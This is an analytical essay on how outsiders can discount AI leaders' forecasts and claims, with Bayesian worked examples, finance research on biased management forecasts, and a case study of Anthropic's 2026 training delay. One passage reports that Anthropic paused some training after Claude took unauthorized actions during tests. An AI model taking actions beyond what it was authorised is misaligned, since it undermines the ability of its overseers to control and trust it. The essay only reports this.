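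Outsiders disagree among themselves about adoption as well. The median expert on the panel expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Mayland compared a new capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city. If he is right, people who forecast adoption from the speed of technical progress will usually expect it too early, whether or not they work for a developer.

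None of the leaders' main economic forecasts is due yet. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. That August someone wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and Musk replied that the estimate was "about right". The panel's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% from the start of 2025 to the end of 2030. Growth at the recent trend would be 6.8%, so the panel expected a slowdown, though not necessarily because of AI.

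Outsiders may also have underestimated investment in AI. In 2025 the median expert expected private investment to reach $260 billion worldwide in 2030, twice the 2024 figure. OpenAI alone announced $110 billion from three investors in February 2026. The forecast could still prove right if investors lose confidence before 2030, but investment is well ahead of it so far.

### Why the two records are hard to compare

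Most leaders don't give probabilities, so their forecasts can't be given a Brier score. Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. If he meant 55%, his score is 0.30, slightly worse than always answering 50%. If he meant 90%, it is 0.81. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, which scores 0.95. That is worse than Musk's score on either reading, but their forecast can be scored without guessing what probability they meant.

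Vague wording also makes some forecasts too easy to count as correct. Altman forecast systems that could find new insights, but on a loose reading, such a system already existed. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a faster way to multiply certain matrices.

The two groups also answered different questions. The institute chose its own, and many were about test scores, which developers work hard to raise once a test becomes popular, so cautious forecasters are likely to be wrong about them. Leaders choose what to predict, and they tend to talk about large changes to the whole economy, where bold forecasters are likely to be wrong. If the institute had asked Musk about MATH scores in 2022, he might have beaten the superforecasters, but they would probably have been less wrong than he was about when AI would take everyone's job.

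People remember leaders' wrong forecasts because the leaders are famous. One panelist called Amodei's forecast about code "a fantastic dud", but a group's median forecast doesn't attract such ridicule. The tournament's superforecasters were at least as wrong about the Olympiad, and few people outside the field have heard about their error.

Taylor found that most of the forecasts for 2025 that she checked had expected too much, including several by people who didn't run an AI company. One predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months of further improvement. She points out that someone who expects little to happen is less likely to make a notable prediction about next year. The gap between outspoken leaders and an anonymous panel could therefore arise because the leaders chose to make predictions, while the panel had to answer whatever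 the institute asked.

Asking both groups the same questions would remove most of these problems. The panel already includes 20 people from leading AI companies, and the institute could publish their scores separately as questions resolve. But 20 people are too few to detect a small difference, and an employee who has seen an unreleased model may not be free to use what she knows. A developer could avoid both problems by having hundreds of its staff answer the panel's questions every month and sending the institute sealed answers to open only after each question resolves.

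## How much an outsider should discount an insider's claim

When an AI executive predicts a breakthrough within a year, an outsider should usually discount the prediction rather than accept it as stated or ignore it because he has something to sell. Insiders know things that outsiders don't, and when AI leaders' dated forecasts have failed, they have mostly expected too much too soon. An outsider can correct for that bias. Discounting a claim therefore means correcting it for the expected bias, then giving the corrected claim less weight.

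### A worked example

Suppose she wants to know how many months it will be until AI can run a research project from start to finish without help. An executive's answer is the sum of three things:

claim = truth + bias + noise

The bias comes from the executive's position. She doesn't know its exact size, but she expects it to be *B*, give or take some uncertainty with variance *T*. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically falls from its average.) The noise is ordinary error, which averages zero and has variance *S*. Her own estimate, which she made before hearing the claim, has variance *P*. To combine the two, she subtracts *B* from the claim and then moves her own estimate toward the result by this fraction of the distance:

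weight = *P* / (*P* + *T* + *S*)

An outsider should revise her estimate more in response to an insider's claim when she is unsure of that estimate, and less when the claim is noisy or its bias is hard to guess.

The following numbers are invented. Her own estimate is 48 months, with a standard deviation of 24, so *P* is 576. The executive says 12 months. She expects someone in his position to name a date 12 months too early, so *B* is −12. The bias and the noise each have a standard deviation of 12, so *T* and *S* are both 144.

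- corrected claim: 12 − (−12) = 24 months
- weight: 576/(576 + 144 + 144) = 2/3
- new estimate: 48 − 2/3 × (48 − 24) = 32 months

She thinks the executive is biased, but his claim still shifts her estimate by 16 months. It also makes her more certain, reducing the standard deviation of her estimate from 24 months to about 14.

If ten executives all say 12 months, averaging their answers cuts the variance of the noise to 14.4. But if they all have the same bias, averaging doesn't reduce *T*. The weight rises only to 576/(576 + 144 + 14.4) ≈ 0.78, and her estimate falls to about 29 months. Adding more such executives can't bring it below 28.8 months.

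Two executives with unrelated biases would be enough to get her to 28.8. So once she has heard one chief executive who needs investors to expect rapid progress, she learns more from one person in a different position than from many others in his.

### Choosing the numbers

The speaker's past forecasts are the best guide to *B*, but there are usually few of them. Suppose she got −12 by averaging the errors in four earlier forecasts, and those errors had a standard deviation of 17 months. The average is then uncertain by about 17/√4 = 8.5 months. Adding the square of 8.5 to *T* lowers the weight from 0.67 to about 0.62 and changes the answer from 32 months to 33, so the claim is still useful despite the short record.

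A predictable bias does less harm than an erratic one because an outsider can correct for it. If she knew that an executive was always 12 months early, apart from noise, *T* would be zero and his corrected claim would deserve a weight of 0.8. If another executive was right on average but his bias varied with a standard deviation of 24 months, his claim would deserve a weight of only 0.44.

The accounting researchers Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia made a similar argument about company reports in 2000. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) explains that investors who know a manager's incentives can remove the bias completely, which makes the report as informative as an honest one. Investors who are unsure of his incentives respond less to his report. In the theory, the manager exaggerates in both cases, even if doing so harms him and fools nobody.

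If an executive in the example honestly expects 24 months and says so, the outsider adds 12 months to correct for the usual bias. She treats his forecast as 36 and moves her own estimate only to 40. To make her understand that he means 24, he has to say 12. Correcting for exaggeration therefore gives speakers a reason to exaggerate, and listeners discount an honest person's claims because of his peers' habits until he has a record of his own.

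The model's fixed bias in months doesn't suit very short or very long forecasts. Someone who says "two months" can't be expected to be 12 months early, so a percentage works better in those cases. The model also assumes that her own estimate is unbiased, which may be wrong.

### Claims without a number

An outsider can assess a claim that has no figure to correct, such as a company's statement that its new model is safe, by estimating how likely the company would be to say this if the model were safe and how likely if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. She multiplies her prior odds that the model is safe by this ratio to get her updated odds.

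Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 4. She expects the company to call a safe model safe 98% of the time. She expects it to call an unsafe one safe 90% of the time, usually because it has missed the danger. In the remaining cases it gives a warning. (These figures are invented too.)

- If the company says the model is safe, she multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.92, and the probability falls from 20% to about 19%.
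- If the company warns that the model is unsafe, she multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and the probability rises to about 56%.

The reassurance is probably true, but she has learned almost nothing from it, because she would have heard it whether or not it was true. She learns much more from the warning, because a company seldom gives one by mistake. A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker's interests, so he is less likely to make it if it is false. American courts normally exclude secondhand evidence, but they sometimes admit such a statement from a person who can't testify, on the theory that people don't say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them.

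A frightening claim counts as a statement against interest only if making it hurts the speaker's interests. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself and proposed a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, with few specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). He may have been wrong about Anthropic's motives, but the proposal isn't evidence that he was, since a company gives up nothing by offering to slow down once everyone else does.

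### Anthropic's training delay

Five months later Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, a delay that might hurt the company. Dario Amodei announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. He said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

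The statement that no incident was involved affects how much anyone can infer. Anthropic had also paused some training around the end of August, after Claude took unauthorized actions during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work until they met set criteria for returning. Almost any company would do something after an embarrassing failure, so that pause is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice unprompted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it has to give something up, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

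It is harder to say how much the November delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But he has an interest in this claim too, because the more the delay set Anthropic back, the stronger the evidence of his sincerity. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether it was "safety-washing". Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and had other uses for its computers until the next. Another commenter replied that if the company were using the pause as cover for racing ahead, an employee would expose it.

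Anthropic also had something to gain. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports both protests and a rise of about 7% in the shares when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. The shares were up 12% later in the day, according to Europa Press' *EEUU.- Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026).

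The share price gave no sign that investors thought the delay would hurt the company, but it is a poor measure of the harm. Rumors had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, and Amodei's assurance that nothing had gone wrong may have relieved investors. The shares had also been trading for only 11 days, so nobody knew how much they normally moved in a day.

An outsider can still work out what the delay should do to her opinion. Suppose she starts at 50% on whether Anthropic would give up a real lead for the sake of safety. Again with invented numbers:

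- If the delay was expensive, a company willing to make sacrifices might announce one 30% of the time and an unwilling company 5% of the time. Her 50% becomes 86%.
- If it was cheap, because it fell in a natural gap between training runs, the figures might be 60% and 50%. Her 50% becomes 55%.
- If she can't tell and thinks each case equally likely, the figures average 45% and 27.5%. Her 50% becomes 62%.

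An outsider would learn more by finding out what Anthropic's computers were doing in December than by rereading the essay. The staff transfers are somewhat better evidence than the delay, because a gap between training runs would explain the delay more easily than the transfers. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

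The pretraining delay may do little for safety. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

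Amodei also announced in the same essay that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research into making later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up while AI takes over its own development. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, which by Lifland's forecasting model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

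The two-to-three-day estimate doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. A company can lose customers by releasing a product six weeks late, even if this hardly delays the technology as a whole, so Anthropic could have lost a lot of business for very little safety. If it did, that would be evidence that its leaders believe in the danger, but they could still be wrong about it.

### How investors treat interested claims

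Investors have long discounted what companies tell them, and researchers can check how well they do it. Rogers and Stocken compared 955 annual earnings forecasts, which managers at 600 companies had issued between 1996 and 2000, with the earnings the companies reported. On average, the managers issued these forecasts about six months before the end of the financial year.

The managers' errors served their own interests, but only where the errors would be hard to catch. When earnings were hard to predict, managers of companies in financial trouble were more optimistic than managers of healthy ones, and managers in industries dominated by a few companies were more pessimistic than managers elsewhere. Phillip Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton that a manager in trouble needs to look as if he has a plan, or the board will replace him. The pessimistic managers were probably trying to make their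 markets look unattractive to newcomers.

Frontier AI has few leading companies and its future is very hard to predict, so it meets both conditions for biased forecasts. The second result also suggests that a gloomy statement can be self-serving. A developer that stresses how expensive or dangerous its work is might be warning the public, discouraging competitors, or both.

The investors in this study corrected for the bias in good news but at first missed it in bad news. When a manager forecast higher earnings than analysts expected, share prices reacted less if the forecast was predictably too high. Prices didn't correct further afterward, so investors seem to have got the discount about right. They took bad news at face value, although it was about as biased as good news, and prices adjusted for the bias only over the following weeks. Stocken's explanation was that people think a manager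 who admits bad news must be telling the truth.

On average, managers who admitted that earnings would fall short of expectations still understated the shortfall. Rogers and Stocken suggest that fear of lawsuits made them disclose news they would rather have kept quiet. Warnings about AI in documents that lawyers require, such as Anthropic's prospectus, could be understated in the same way, so anyone who treats every admission as the whole truth may underestimate the danger.

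Each of these forecasts predicts a single number a few months ahead, which can then be checked against audited accounts. Stocken noted that even this check had weakened after accounting scandals such as the one at the telecommunications company WorldCom, because companies had been misstating the results too. An AI company that forecasts how much of its code AI will write, and later reports the figure itself, could also misstate the result.

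Not everyone discounts an insider's claims. Stock analysts often work for banks that do business with the companies they rate, and they tend to rate those companies too highly. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) found that large investors traded as if each rating were one step lower. They bought no more than usual when an analyst recommended buying, and they sold when he recommended holding. They discounted positive ratings further if the analyst had ties to the company. Small investors took the ratings literally, whether or not the analyst had such ties, and lost money as a result.

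Large investors are professionals who read hundreds of ratings and soon learn which were wrong. Most people who hear an AI executive's forecast are more like small investors, since they have seen few earlier forecasts and nobody tells them how those turned out.

Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar also found a way to tell strategic misstatement from sincere optimism, which is usually difficult from outside. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) compares the recommendations and earnings forecasts that the same analyst issues at the same time. An analyst who is sincerely overoptimistic about a company should be too positive in both. One who wants to attract small investors has reason to inflate the recommendation, which they follow, but no such reason to inflate the forecast. An outsider could similarly compare an AI executive's interviews with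 the assumptions in his company's hiring plans or supplier contracts.

Outsiders can discount an insider's claim too much. *Management forecast credibility and underreaction to news* (Ng, Tuna and Verdi, 2013) found that share prices at first moved too little in response to managers' forecasts, then drifted further in the same direction. The effect was weaker for companies whose forecasts were more credible. Investors therefore gave managers' forecasts too little weight, especially when the managers had weaker reputations.

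### When the speaker admits the interest

One common remedy is to make advisers disclose their conflicts of interest, so that listeners can discount the advice themselves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jars up close, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

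Advisers who wanted a high guess suggested about $20 on average when their interest was kept secret, and about $24 when the guessers knew about it. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more, guessing about $6 below it instead of $3. But the advice was $4 higher, so their guesses were still more than a dollar higher and further from the truth.

The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, as Fischer and Verrecchia's theory predicts. They may also have felt less obliged to be fair to someone who had been warned. In the model's terms, disclosure changed *B*, and the listeners corrected for slightly more than the old bias.

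An executive who begins "of course, I run an AI company, so I'm biased" therefore gives listeners no reason to discount his claims less, though his candor tempts them to. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the student advisers, unlike an executive who expects to make forecasts for another ten years, had no reputation to protect.

### Correcting the budgets of public projects

Governments face a similar problem with planners of railways and hospitals, who nearly always underestimate their cost. In 2002 the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large British public projects for the Treasury. The Treasury then told planners to correct for "optimism bias" by adding a percentage to their estimates. For capital costs, the upper limit was 24% for ordinary buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment development.

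Planners start with the upper limit of the correction and may reduce it only as they produce evidence, rather than assurances, that they have dealt with particular causes of overruns, such as an unclear specification.

Two years later the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI used the record of earlier projects to produce more detailed figures for British transport projects. For a railway, planners had to add 40% to the estimated cost to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to cut the chance of an overrun to 20%. The corrections for roads were 15% and 32%.

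Outsiders who discount a claim based on the record of similar claims don't have to argue about motives. If similar projects have overrun, the government budgets £157 million for a railway planned at £100 million, without deciding whether the planner is lying, hopeful or unlucky.

We can't yet correct AI forecasts this precisely. There are records for dozens of railways, but only a handful of dated forecasts by AI leaders have come due, and two executives who predict "superintelligence" may not mean the same thing. The Treasury's percentages still suggest that the correction should be larger for things nobody has built before. Planners who know about a 57% correction can start from a lower estimate, so anyone who uses such figures has to keep updating them.

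### Discounting twice

A railway planner might add 25% to a £100 million estimate for unexpected costs. If the government then adds 57% to the total, the budget rises to £196 million and covers some risks twice.

Listeners can also discount an AI executive's claim twice for the same bias. In the worked example, the outsider turned a claim of 12 months into 24 and gave that figure a weight of two thirds, which already allowed for her uncertainty about the bias. If she then remembers that he owns shares and halves the weight, her estimate becomes 40 months. But his shares were one of the reasons she expected a bias, so she shouldn't discount for them again.

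An outsider can easily miss that someone else has already discounted a claim. The superforecaster Dan Mayland thought hard about how far to trust Demis Hassabis before giving his odds on the Millennium Prize Problems. A reader who adjusts Mayland's forecast for Hassabis's bias is repeating a correction Mayland has already made. An executive who was mocked for an earlier forecast may also have added a year to what he really expects.

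The opposite mistake is to count a claim twice. If the outsider based her estimate of 48 months on interviews with other AI executives, it isn't independent of the new claim, and treating the two as independent will make her too confident.

### Outsiders' own positions

The example so far assumes that the outsider's estimate of 48 months is uncertain but unbiased. But outsiders have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. If people like her tend to guess 12 months too late, she should first correct her own estimate to 36 months. Combining that with the executive's claim, still corrected to 24 months, gives her 28 months instead of the 32 she got by ignoring her own bias.

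Critics and evaluators have positions too. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible so that governments can negotiate an international slowdown. Its estimate that Anthropic's delay achieves almost nothing supports that argument. This is a reason to check the assumptions in its model, which the group has put online, rather than to dismiss the estimate. Lifland's admission that the model probably understates the delay makes him slightly more credible, since it weakens his own case.

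The same test applies to anyone who says that AI executives are exaggerating. A professor whose field would look outdated if the executives were right also has something to lose by changing her mind, as does a journalist who has called AI a bubble for three years.

### A procedure

The steps below are in this order because readers can judge a speaker's interests more fairly before they know whether they like the conclusion. They use as an example the claim in Amodei's November essay that AI "may be capable" in the near future of building its own successors without any human intervention or understanding.

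1. Fix the claim. Write down what would have to happen, by when and with what probability. Amodei gave neither a date nor a probability, so an outsider has to ask him for them or choose her own. If she decides that he meant 2028 and it doesn't happen, part of the error is hers.

2. Find the interest. Decide which answer would help the speaker, and with which audience. An early date makes Anthropic's models sound powerful and supports the law that Amodei wants, but it also invites protests and limits on Anthropic's own research. If she can't tell which effect is stronger, she should set *B* near zero and make *T* large. That means leaving the claim as it is and giving it less weight.

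3. Check the record, using forecasts of the same kind. Amodei's prediction about AI writing code was several months early for his own company and much further off for the industry, so he probably needs less correction when he talks about what happens inside Anthropic. One past error isn't much to go on. Rogers and Stocken expected managers' previous errors to predict their next ones and found only a weak link that could have been chance. Investors do seem to pay attention to longer records, as *Capital Market Consequences of Managers' Voluntary Disclosure Styles* reports that share prices react more to news from managers whose earlier forecasts were accurate.

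4. Compare the claim with what the speaker does. Someone who expected AI to start building its successors soon would probably move staff to security and alignment, as Anthropic has. He might also adopt the waiting period he recommends to others. Anthropic chose 14 days instead of 60 to 90, which Reuters attributes to pressure from investors and competitors. That is plausible, since a company that waits alone pays the whole cost. It also means that the 14 days are a better guide to what Anthropic will give up than to what Amodei believes.

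5. Seek outside measurement, preferably from someone with a different interest. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is more useful here than anything Amodei could say about the near future, even with much of the evidence redacted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found a nonprofit that works on AI standards, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" when Fortune (2026) interviewed him about the earlier pauses. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee. If it lets them publish what they find, they could report whether the company kept to its 14 days and what it did with its computers during the six weeks.
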